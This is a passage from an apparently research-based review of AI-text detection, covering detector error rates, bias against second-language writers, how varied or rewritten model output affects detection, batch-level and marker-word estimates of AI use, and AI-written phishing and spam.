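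Pangram, a commercial detector, had the same weakness on this task. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5's rewrites to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer's. The rate had no clear relationship to a model's release date, but it varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Pangram's maker has since retired that version. A newer version may do better on these models, but it could have the same problem with future ones.

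The outputs of new models can still share a common pattern when older detectors miss them. A classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites alone caught 97.4% of them, so the older detectors had learned a different pattern. A defender with access to the new model can correct this by collecting samples to train on.

### Short passages

Every measure based on averages is less reliable for short texts. In the four-word example, changing one word moved the Binoculars score from 0.88 to 1.12. In a 400-word text, the same change would move it by about 0.002. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars performed better on longer documents.

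Jabarian and Imas tested passages of fewer than 50 words, which are closer in length to many phishing messages. Pangram's false positive rate was at most 2.5% in any genre, and GPTZero's was at most 3.3%. GPTZero missed up to 20% of short AI-written restaurant reviews, and Pangram missed up to 6.7%. Both missed a larger share of news passages by some models, but there were probably only nine news passages per model, judging from the percentages. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short texts. Pangram's results show that detection is possible at this length, but a false positive rate of 2.5% would be too high for a busy mail server.

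A detector can also give inconsistent verdicts on a longer text, depending on where the passage it checks begins and ends. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes an essay of about 5,000 words that the writer Freddie deBoer says he wrote without AI. The detector Pangram labeled a 300-word section as entirely AI-written, with high confidence, but labeled the whole essay as entirely human and smaller pieces of the section as human. This is one writer's account of one essay, and it came to light because the detector had failed, so it isn't evidence of how often such errors happen.

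### Second-language writers

Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of essays by people taking TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. One proposed explanation is that second-language writers use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their writing more predictable.

Later results suggest that some detectors, but not all, are biased against non-native English writers. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for English learners, whether or not the grammar had been corrected. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for applicants who had taken an English test.

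Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran the largest comparison, on 135,389 manuscripts from an editing service for second-language writers. On the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged 0.0%, DivEye 0.4%, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and the simplest surprisal-based detectors nearly everything. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a common scale and used a cutoff of 0.5, so some of the worst rates may reflect a bad cutoff. They also tested no AI-written text, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Binoculars missed most of Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrites.

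Park and colleagues also tested the detectors on each manuscript before and after a professional editor corrected it. Editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The author and content stayed the same, so both detectors were responding partly to how polished the writing was.

### Human writing that AI has edited

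Many people ask a model to improve a draft they wrote. According to Isley and colleagues, GPTZero's "AI" label includes human text that AI has rewritten. Whether such a flag is an error depends on what the detector is used for. A university that allows help with grammar might consider it a false accusation, but for a team tracing phishing emails it could be correct and useful, because a model did choose some of the words.

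Some products also offer a "mixed" verdict for documents that are part human and part AI, but counting these verdicts as AI use produces more false positives. When Isley and colleagues did this for the essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram's false positive rate rose from at most 0.1% to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Each applicant submitted several essays, so Pangram wrongly flagged at least one essay for 6.3% to 11.9% of applicants.

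Short or heavily edited AI passages within a longer document are harder still to detect. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) summarizes research in which detectors did poorly on documents where human and AI sentences alternated often or where people had edited the AI sentences. Detectors also disagree about whole documents. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero agreed on 88.2% of 1,000 articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human, but nobody knows which was right.

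### What one verdict means

*Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), a linguist's newsletter article, questions what a tool's overall accuracy implies about any single text. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 abstracts are AI rewrites. By a rough calculation from Nakajima and Mizuno's figures, Pangram would wrongly flag about two human abstracts. If GPT-5 wrote the rewrites, Pangram would catch about 94 of them, so 98% of its flags would be correct. If Muse-Glimmer wrote them, it would catch about 20, and 91% of its flags would be correct.

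Those figures are based on a false positive rate of 0.02%, which comes from a single error in 5,000 abstracts. The 95% confidence interval extends to 0.11%, and at that upper bound Pangram would wrongly flag about 11 abstracts, and only 65% of its flags in the Muse-Glimmer case would be correct. A "human" verdict would also be weak evidence that no model was involved, since Pangram would give that verdict to 80 of the 100 rewrites.

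### Are people starting to write like models?

If people adopt the phrasing of the chatbots they use, human and AI writing will become harder to tell apart. In a possible sign of this, Park and colleagues found that professional editing changed detector scores less after ChatGPT's release than before it. For example, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's score by an average of 0.038 before the release and 0.013 after it. They suggest that people's writing has come to resemble the text developers use to train detectors.

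People using AI would produce the same pattern. Second-language writers may have had a model polish their manuscripts before sending them to an editor, which would leave the editor less to change. GPTZero labeled 0.3% of the 2022 admissions essays and 29.4% of the 2025 essays as AI-written, a rise that Isley and colleagues interpret as AI use. Such a large change in three years seems more likely to come from applicants using chatbots than from applicants learning to write like chatbots, though both could contribute.

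Changes in the models may also limit the damage. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors for three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A person who had picked up GPT-4's writing habits might therefore write no more like GPT-5.6 than anyone else does. A detector that also covers older models would not offer this protection.

Commercial detectors have low false positive rates in large tests, but all of those tests used human writing from before ChatGPT or from the days just after its release. Researchers choose old writing because they can be confident that no chatbot produced it, but the rates may not hold for new writing if people now write differently. Institutions already use these detectors on new writing. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one category of submissions and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Measuring the false positive rate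 on such papers would require recent writing by people whom researchers had observed working without AI.

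## Does more varied output escape detection?

Detectors of AI-written text have scored well mostly on text that models produced with ordinary settings in response to simple requests. But users can change how a model selects words, ask it for varied answers, or have it rewrite a draft to sound more human. Researchers have tested detectors on only some of these kinds of text.

### Variety is not human resemblance

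Diversity, human resemblance and detectability are separate properties, so more varied output is not necessarily more human or harder to detect. Diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. Human resemblance is how closely they match what people write in the same situation. Detectability is how well a particular detector can tell them from human text.

Extreme cases show that the diversity of a program's output does not determine whether it looks human. A program that answered every request with random letters would have extremely diverse output, but nobody would mistake it for human writing. If a program instead answered every request with the same paragraph from an old newspaper, its output would have no diversity, yet a detector that judges one text at a time would probably label the paragraph human. A detector that stored a signature of the first copy could still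 identify every later one.

Measurements of real models support the same conclusion. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares four base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. It reports that tuning reduces diversity on standard measures, but that there was no statistically significant difference in how far the base and tuned versions were from human style. With only four pairs, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

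The same texts can be more varied on one measure and less varied on another. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, examined 200 texts from a public collection. The AI texts were more predictable to a language model than the human ones, with an average perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal) of 30.2, compared with 40.0. But they were harder to compress, shrinking to 58.7% of their original size, compared with 54.1% for the human texts, which suggests a wider range of words. Short texts also compress less well, so a difference in length could produce the same gap.

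### Changing how a model draws its words

The most direct way to vary a model's output is to change its sampling settings, such as temperature, which control how each token is drawn. Dubois and colleagues took 2,000 human texts from the RAID benchmark and had Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, write a counterpart to each one under each of 37 configurations of these settings, producing 74,000 AI texts.

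The configurations that favored likely words produced repetitive text with a narrower vocabulary than people use. Five configurations came close to the human level of variety. The most extreme configurations far exceeded it and often produced nonsense, with grammatical errors and switches into other languages. In the worst case, the average perplexity was about 14,500, compared with 14 for the human texts.

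Binoculars, which compares a text's surprisal with its expected surprisal, had an AUROC of about 0.99 on much of the less varied text and about 0.01 on some of the most varied text. In three of the configurations closest to human variety, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.92, so matching human variety made the detector less accurate, but it still worked.

An AUROC of 0.01 means that a random AI text gets a more AI-like score than a random human text only 1% of the time. The scores separate the two groups as well as they would at an AUROC of 0.99, but in the wrong order.

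The earlier example of four-word texts shows how this happens. The expected surprisal was 0.938. Four common words score 0.693/0.938, or 0.74, which is below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars flags the text. Four rare words score 1.609/0.938, or 1.72. Binoculars classifies any text above the threshold as human, so it doesn't flag this one, even though 1.72 is much further than 0.74 from the human average of about 1.

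Dubois and colleagues point out that a second threshold, for high scores, would fix this problem. The detector would then flag text that is either suspiciously predictable or suspiciously unpredictable, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each threshold wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, together they would wrongly flag 2%, and the extra errors would probably fall on people whose writing is unusual, such as poets.

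An AUROC near 0.5 is worse for a defender than one near 0. It usually means that the scores of human and AI texts overlap so much that the detector can do no better than guess. In one configuration, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.44, and its scores for the two groups overlapped completely. On the same texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.07, which becomes 0.93 if the rule is reversed, so text that one detector can't identify can be easy for another to detect.

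An AUROC of 0.5 can also be misleading. If half of the AI texts scored far below the human texts and the other half far above them, the AUROC would be 0.5, but two thresholds would catch every AI text. A defender who expects attackers to use many different settings should look at the distribution of scores as well as the AUROC.

Much of the text that reversed Binoculars' scores would have been useless to an attacker, since a nonsensical phishing email won't persuade anyone. But some milder configurations also reversed the scores, and their text may have been more readable.

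### Training on many settings at once

Dubois and colleagues also trained RoBERTa classifiers on the same material. Classifiers trained on text from only one kind of setting often failed on others. Those trained on the highest-temperature text were right only 52% to 54% of the time on text from most other kinds of setting, barely better than guessing. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey, describes earlier work in which accuracy fell by 21% when the test text came from a different sampling method than the training text.

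Training on a mixture of all the configurations solved most of this problem, producing a classifier that was at least 95% accurate on every kind of setting. A comparable change to Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT replaced one of the models behind each score with a mixture. It helped only slightly, and not with the settings that had caused the most trouble.

The classifier's remaining weakness was mainly with human text. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test texts with news articles from a source the classifier had not seen, its average accuracy fell to 72%. If half of the test texts were human and the classifier still caught about 96% of the AI texts, it must have wrongly flagged about half of the news articles. The researchers suspect that it had learned the peculiarities of its human training texts. Even a classifier trained on every kind of AI output can fail if its sample of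 human writing is too narrow.

These results come from one small model writing in English and from three detectors, none of them commercial. The statistical detectors were built from the model that wrote the text and its tuned version, which gave them an unusual advantage, since a defender rarely knows which model an attacker used.

### Asking a model for variety

Most users never change a model's sampling settings, but anyone can ask for more varied answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to do this, based on a theory of why models become repetitive.

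Zhang and colleagues trace the repetition to preference training, because raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers to a question had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. If several answers are equally good, training on such ratings changes their probabilities as follows:

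$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$, and $\pi^*(y)$ is the probability after training. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how strongly raters prefer typical text, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its base version. Whenever $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so the distribution becomes more peaked. Suppose a base model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\gamma = 3$, these become 78%, 17% and 5%. The ranking stays the same, which fits the evidence that pretraining largely determines which answers a model prefers.

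In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several possible answers and its estimate of each one's probability. The idea is that a model's most typical response to such a request is itself a varied set. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, as measured by embeddings.

Zhang and colleagues print some of the stories that models wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". Three stories from direct requests all continued with "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold". Three from verbalized sampling were about an email from a friend, the last star in the universe and a disc jockey who collapsed. A signature that searched for the name "Elara" would have matched all three stories from direct requests and none of the three from verbalized sampling. The researchers picked these stories as illustrations, so the examples don't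 show how often such a difference occurs.

In simulated conversations about donating to charity, verbalized sampling made models' replies more varied, approaching the human level, and brought the amounts the models agreed to give closer to what people gave. But the models' language was still more complex than people's.

Part of the gain may come simply from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for all the answers together gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. In Zhang and colleagues' study, human raters scored the diversity of jokes on a four-point scale at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain requests for several jokes at once, and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling had a clearer lead on poems and stories.

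### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Verbalized sampling relies on a gap between the distributions a model can describe and the ones it samples from. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between option A with a probability of 70% and option B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the correct proportions.

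The researchers measured such errors with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Always choosing A gives a distance of (0.3 + 0.3)/2, or 0.3, and a perfect match gives 0. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.43 or more for every method that asked for one answer at a time, and 0.03 for the two methods that asked the model to describe the distribution. Jang and colleagues note that their descriptive method has the same structure as verbalized sampling.

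Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some tasks, the model's score for its top option was 14 points higher than for the next one. A 70/30 split requires a gap of only ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, after dividing by the temperature, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

Retraining can narrow the gap between the probabilities a model is asked for and those it produces. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model that a coin should land heads 0.5% of the time, but the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The best method that left the model unchanged removed only 19% of its error across a range of such tasks. After training that rewarded results the model produced too rarely, the probability of heads fell to 4.1%. These tests involve choices from short lists, such as coin flips and survey answers, so they are weak evidence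 about the wording of a whole email or program.

### No direct test against detectors

No published study appears to have tested whether verbalized sampling makes text harder for AI-text detectors to recognize. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity and quality, which don't establish how detectable the text is.

A less typical answer may contain less typical words, which would raise its surprisal and could move it toward the human range. But the model could also tell an unusual story in very predictable sentences. Binoculars flagged the passage about the capybara astrophysicist despite its odd subject. A direct test would compare detection rates for answers to the same requests with and without verbalized sampling, at a fixed false positive rate, and include human answers.

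Prompting for diversity has limits. In Jangra and Muresan's programming tests, the best strategy reached only about 70% of human diversity. In Hortea and colleagues' experiment, most versions of one program part switched to the same new encoding.

### Rewriting text to sound human

Asking a model to sound more human can make its text less like human writing, by at least one measure. Creanga and Dinu had Mistral 7B, an open model, rewrite machine-written texts three times to sound more human. Verb diversity, the number of different verbs in a text divided by the total number of verbs, rose from 0.77 to 0.92, while the average for human text was 0.57.

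A RoBERTa classifier still flagged 95% of the rewritten texts, down from 100% before rewriting. According to the paper's abstract, rewriting made the texts easier to detect, but these results show the reverse. The change in verb diversity is smaller than it looks, because short texts repeat fewer words, and the rewritten texts had about 18 verbs each while the human texts had about 62. The averages imply roughly 17 different verbs in a rewritten text and 35 in a human one.

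The same classifier flagged 76.3% of human texts, a figure the paper links in one place to academic abstracts, so its 95% detection rate on rewritten texts means little. A threshold strict enough to remove these false alarms caught only 1.2% of machine-written text. The paper also reports an AUROC of 1.000 on academic abstracts, which is hard to reconcile with these figures because it would imply that some threshold separates human and machine-written abstracts almost completely.

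In a related test, Creanga and Dinu had the model write for a child, a general reader and an academic. The only texts that the classifier passed as human had unusually little verb diversity, so repetition rather than variety helped text escape this detector.

Imitating a specific author had a clearer effect. When Epoch AI asked three leading models to write in the style of specific authors, commercial detectors missed more of the texts than when it made plain requests on the same topics.

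| Detector | Missed, plain requests | Missed, imitation | Missed, imitation of scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 18% | 29% |

These figures count a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the overall miss rates for imitation to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. The detectors did much better on imitated fiction, missing 1% to 5%. Epoch AI didn't measure whether the imitations were more varied than the plain texts, so the experiment shows the effect of resembling human writing rather than of being more varied. The detectors still caught most of the imitations.

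### Looking beneath the wording

Rewriting usually changes a text's style more than its content. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector based on this difference. A language model restates the text in a plain, uniform style, keeping its ideas but removing much of its original wording. In one example, a short story about a lost puppy is reduced to one sentence, in which Jane finds the puppy and returns it to its owner. The model also writes a second version that keeps the style but replaces the ideas. An existing detector then scores the original and both versions, and a classifier combines the scores.

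Bao and colleagues tested this on 16,000 texts, half of which they used for development. The collection included AI texts that people or software had altered to sound human. The alterations moved the texts' own scores toward the human range, but the scores of their plain restatements stayed more stable. On the altered texts, the combined detector's AUROC was 22.3% higher than that of a strong existing detector.

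The approach resembles Perriot's proposal to simplify the code of metamorphic viruses until their variants looked alike. Both are limited because they depend on some feature surviving the disguise. Bao and colleagues assume that the ideas came from a model and remain the same after rewriting. If a person supplied the ideas and used a model only for the wording, there would be less to detect. The study concerned altered wording, but diversity prompting also changes the ideas, so the results may not carry over.

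### Removing one signal and adding another

More varied output escapes a detector when it moves the feature the detector uses into the human range. A signature based on a recurring character's name fails once the model stops using that name. Fast-DetectGPT failed where the scores of human and AI texts overlapped. But a change that moves text past the human range, as when Binoculars' scores reversed, creates a different signal.

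A new signal can also appear when a model stops giving its usual answer and starts repeating another. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of attempts. A rule that looked only for 42 would have become useless, but a defender who collected a few new answers would soon have noticed the repeated 37s.

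Defenders can learn to detect disguised text by retraining their classifiers on it. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) tests this with classifiers for text that people and AI write together. Before retraining, accuracy on lightly disguised text was 77% when GPT-4o had supplied the AI writing and 68% when Claude had. Adding such text to the training data raised accuracy to about 95% in both cases and hardly changed performance on ordinary text. The retrained classifiers also did fairly well on text disguised by a different model, GPT-5.1, with an AUROC above 0.94.

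These gains depend on having examples similar to what the attacker produces. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) finds that detectors with near-perfect accuracy on familiar material often perform poorly on new prompts, models and datasets. Changes in features such as pronouns, verb tense and the passive voice helped predict the drops in accuracy, but which features mattered differed between detectors. A detector's success against one kind of variation is therefore a poor predictor of its success against another.

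A better method can reduce the need to retrain. The detector in *SPADE* learns two artificial contexts, one for AI-written text and one for human text, and checks which makes a new text more probable to a language model. *SPADE* trains this detector and a rival on the same examples, then tests both on two unfamiliar benchmarks at a 5% false positive rate. Its detector caught 92.9% of AI texts on one benchmark and 84.0% on the other, while the rival caught 68.7% and 22.8%. Both benchmarks consist largely of text from tuned models, so these figures don't show how well the detector would handle output deliberately made more varied.

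## Is a batch of outputs easier to recognize than a single one?

In Parikh's tree test, models answered "oak" 95% of the time and students 31%, so a single "oak" is weak evidence that a model gave the answer. Ten answers from one source are much better evidence. At those rates, if the answers are independent, at least eight of the ten will be "oak" about 99% of the time for models and 0.2% of the time for students. Criminals often send thousands of messages, so defenders may have large batches to examine, but most tests of AI-text detectors judge one text at a time.

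### A limit on judging one text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that human and AI text can be too similar for any detector to separate them well. Their limit uses the total variation distance (TV), the measure that Jang and colleagues applied to GPT-4o's choices. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any one group of texts. If 12% of AI texts and 2% of human texts contain a certain phrase, for example, the distance is at least 0.10. For every detector,

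$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

To prove this, suppose a detector wrongly flags a share $x$ of human texts. By the definition of TV, it can flag at most a share $\min(x + \text{TV}, 1)$ of AI texts. AUROC is the average share of AI texts flagged as $x$ runs from 0 to 1, so averaging this maximum over $x$ gives the formula.

A distance of 0.1 limits AUROC to 0.595, and a distance of 0.5 limits it to 0.875. The limit is tighter for a defender who can tolerate few false alarms. At a distance of 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Catching 90% of AI texts at that false positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.89.

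Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because better models imitate people more closely, which reduces the distance. They found this trend in small models trained on artificial data and in four sizes of GPT-2. For GPT-2 they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, since nobody can estimate the probability of every possible text. This simplification can hide differences but not create them. More importantly, GPT-2 is a base model, and later training that makes a chatbot more repetitive moves it away from human writing, however fluent it is. On the tree question, the distance between Parikh's models and students is at least 0.64.

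### What more samples add

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to a single observation, and that defenders can often collect more. In their example, an investigator who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can use all of its posts together to judge whether a person or a model wrote them.

An example with two coins shows why this helps. One lands heads 50% of the time and the other 60%, so the distance between them is 0.1. After one flip, the best possible AUROC for telling them apart is 0.55, which is below even Sadasivan and colleagues' limit. Counting heads gives an AUROC of about 0.92 after 100 flips and about 0.998 after 400. Each flip is no more informative than before, but the expected gap in the number of heads grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the random variation grows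 only with its square root.

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation (TV) distance between two sets of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as the sets grow, unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed to tell the sources apart grows, at worst, with $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance can quadruple the number.

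Their experiments support the general trend better than the exact figures. In one test, they trained a simple classifier on news and Wikipedia passages written by people and by GPT-2. Its AUROC was 73% when it judged one passage and 97% when it judged two from the same source. If the classifier's scores followed a bell curve, combining two independent scores would raise the AUROC to only about 81%. One possible explanation for the larger gain is that the same passage appeared in many pairs, some used for training and others for testing, which would inflate the result.

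The theory also assumes that every sample in a set comes from the same source. It initially assumes that the samples are independent, but Chakraborty and colleagues extend it to dependent samples and find that detection then requires more of them.

### Fifty messages at a time

Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of a phishing campaign's messages and 1% of ordinary ones. A rule that flags every message with the phrase would miss 80% of the campaign and wrongly flag 1% of ordinary mail.

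Now suppose a defender sorts messages into batches of 50, each from one source, and flags any batch in which at least five messages contain the phrase. If the messages are independent, this rule catches 98% of the campaign's batches and wrongly flags about one in 6,900 ordinary batches.

The ordinary rate of 1% applies when honest senders don't use the attacker's model. If they do, and the phrase also appears in 20% of the messages it writes for them, the ordinary rate rises with the share of honest messages that the model writes.

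| Honest messages written with the model | Ordinary messages with the phrase | Ordinary batches flagged | Campaign batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.015% | 98% |
| 21% | 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 47% | 10% | 57% | 98% |
| 100% | 20% | 98% | 98% |

In the last row, the phrase is equally common in both kinds of batch, so it can't separate them at any threshold or batch size. In the second row, a larger batch of 200 messages with a threshold of 25 would let the rule catch more than 99% of the campaign's batches and wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary batch in 10,000.

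The second row is realistic for some kinds of writing. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped write about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. However, these estimates cover all models, and different models write differently.

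Whether the messages in a batch are independent matters as much as the ordinary rate. Suppose each ordinary batch is one newsletter sent to 50 people. Either all 50 copies contain the phrase or none do, so the rule wrongly flags 1% of ordinary batches instead of 0.015%. If the campaign's 50 messages are also copies of one text, the rule catches only 20% of its batches, and a batch is no more informative than a single message. Real campaigns fall between identical copies and independent messages, because reworded versions of one message share more than separately written messages do.

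The defender must also find the batch. If only ten of the 50 messages belong to the campaign and the rest are ordinary, the rule catches about 8% of such batches, even at the original 1% rate. The defender needs a way to group messages before counting phrases, such as by shared sender, link or account, and that information may already be enough to expose the campaign.

### Estimating a share without judging any one text

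Researchers have used pooled evidence most extensively to estimate how much scientific writing involves AI. The basic calculation reverses the one behind the table. If a phrase appears in 1% of human texts, 20% of AI texts and 5% of a mixed collection, then AI wrote about (5 − 1)/(20 − 1), or 21%, of the collection. Researchers can estimate this share without identifying which texts AI wrote.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this idea to peer reviews for AI conferences. They measured how often each adjective appeared in human reviews from before ChatGPT and in reviews they had a language model write. They found the mixture of the two that best explained the newer reviews. In one conference's reviews, "meticulous" had become nearly 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence. The estimated share of substantially AI-modified text ranged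 from 6.5% to 16.9% across four conferences. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant increase.

The method estimated the share of AI reviews to within 2.4 percentage points in test collections that mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions. The best detector that classified texts individually had errors of up to 11.2 points on the same task. A detector's mistakes on single texts don't necessarily cancel out when its results are added up. If it wrongly flags 5% of human texts, a collection with no AI text will appear to contain 5%.

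In the same study, the researchers compared, for each paper, the review most similar to the others with the one least similar. The estimated AI share was higher among the most similar reviews.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates language model use without needing examples of AI-written text. The method comes from studies of pandemic deaths, which compare actual deaths with the number predicted from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, the researchers predicted how often each word would appear in 2024 from its frequency in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. They then counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list of such words. The excess over the predicted count implied that language models had processed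 at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. Kobak and colleagues state that their method cannot identify individual abstracts.

Their figure is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any listed word. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tightened this minimum in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The extra 17 points can only have come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so models must have processed at least 17/67, or 25%, of all abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the calculation with sets of words chosen to give the highest reliable minimum. They estimated that 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance by the end of 2025, counting any paper in which a model helped with at least one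 part.

### The rate nobody can observe

All of these estimates depend on how often the words would appear today if language models didn't exist. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate this by extending a linear trend from 2018–2022, and they acknowledge that the method becomes less reliable over time, partly because people may pick up the models' vocabulary or deliberately avoid it. It recovered the true share to within two points in simulations, but simulations can't show whether the trend would have continued without language models.

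Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, show how much this assumption matters. They counted 38 words that language models favor in 207,111 astronomy papers. Their examples of assisted writing were 392 papers whose authors disclosed AI use. They estimated that models had assisted with 54% of the 2025 papers. Other assumptions about the unobservable baseline rate raised the estimate to as much as 80%, and the lowest figure from any of their checks was 36%. With so many papers, chance error is small, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the baseline. Someone filtering email has the same difficulty, because the ordinary rate in the phishing example is also changing as honest senders adopt AI.

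Marker words are much weaker evidence about a single text than about a batch. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) examined 1.8 million articles and found marker words 81.8% more often than earlier trends predicted. But 45.6% of the newer abstracts contained none of them, and a rule that flagged any abstract with a marker word would have wrongly flagged 33% of the abstracts from before ChatGPT's release.

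Marker words also go out of date. Saad and Ting found that the extra use of these words in AI-assisted papers fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026, which they attribute to authors avoiding words known as signs of AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites earlier findings that several marker words declined sharply after early 2024, when people learned to associate them with AI, while others such as "significant" kept rising. Newer models may also use the early marker words less, according to *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026). *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models favor "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, and that these words did not rise clearly above their expected frequency until 2025.

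A large collection of outputs can compensate for weak markers, but only if someone keeps the list of markers current. Scientists can wait a year to see which words became more common, but a defender needs the list while a phishing campaign is still running.

### Spam and fake accounts

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected. They calibrated three AI-text detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release. They conservatively estimated that, by April 2025, AI was generating at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise attacks, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money.

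Barracuda had already identified the emails in the study as malicious, so the study measures how many attackers use AI and does not show that signs of AI writing help to catch them. The attackers' methods seem to have changed little. According to Columbia Engineering, the lead author, Hao, said that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, which makes spam harder to detect. Clumsy writing once helped filters and readers spot phishing, and polished text removes that clue.

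Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) gives evidence that attackers use models to produce several versions of one email. It prints two spam emails that seem to be reworded versions of the same message, and suggests that attackers compare versions to see which get past filters and attract more clicks. Rewording makes exact signatures less effective, but clustering software might still group the versions as one campaign.

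Personalized messages give defenders less shared content to look for. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, researchers automatically searched the web for information about each person and had a model write them a tailored email. People clicked almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails written by either a person or a model. Two emails about different people's jobs and hobbies may share little except the link and the model's habitual phrasing. If honest senders use the same model, the phrasing is less useful for detection than the link.

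An investigator looking for fake accounts can pool the posts of one account, as Chakraborty and colleagues propose, or compare posts across many accounts. Pooling can show that a model probably wrote the posts, but not that the account is fake, because many people have a chatbot polish everything they publish. Comparing accounts can show that they repeat one another, but genuine users can do this too. Supporters of a political campaign repeat slogans, and customers who ask the same chatbot to tidy their product reviews may end up with similar sentences. Similar wording is therefore a reason to look for other connections, such as accounts created on the same day or controlled from the same device.

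### What a model provider can see

A company that runs a language model receives the requests as well as the answers, so unlike an outside defender, it may not need to infer an author's purpose from the finished text. It can see that one account asked for 50 versions of a false bank notice, even if each email later goes to a different mail server. It can also check whether several accounts share payment details or send nearly identical requests at similar times. This solves the problem of finding the batch, which reduced detection from 98% to 8% in the phishing example.

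A provider can also measure the ordinary rate directly. If a phrase appears in 20% of the phishing emails its model writes, the provider can check how often the phrase appears in the emails the model writes for other users. An outside defender can sample the same model but has to guess what honest users ask it for.

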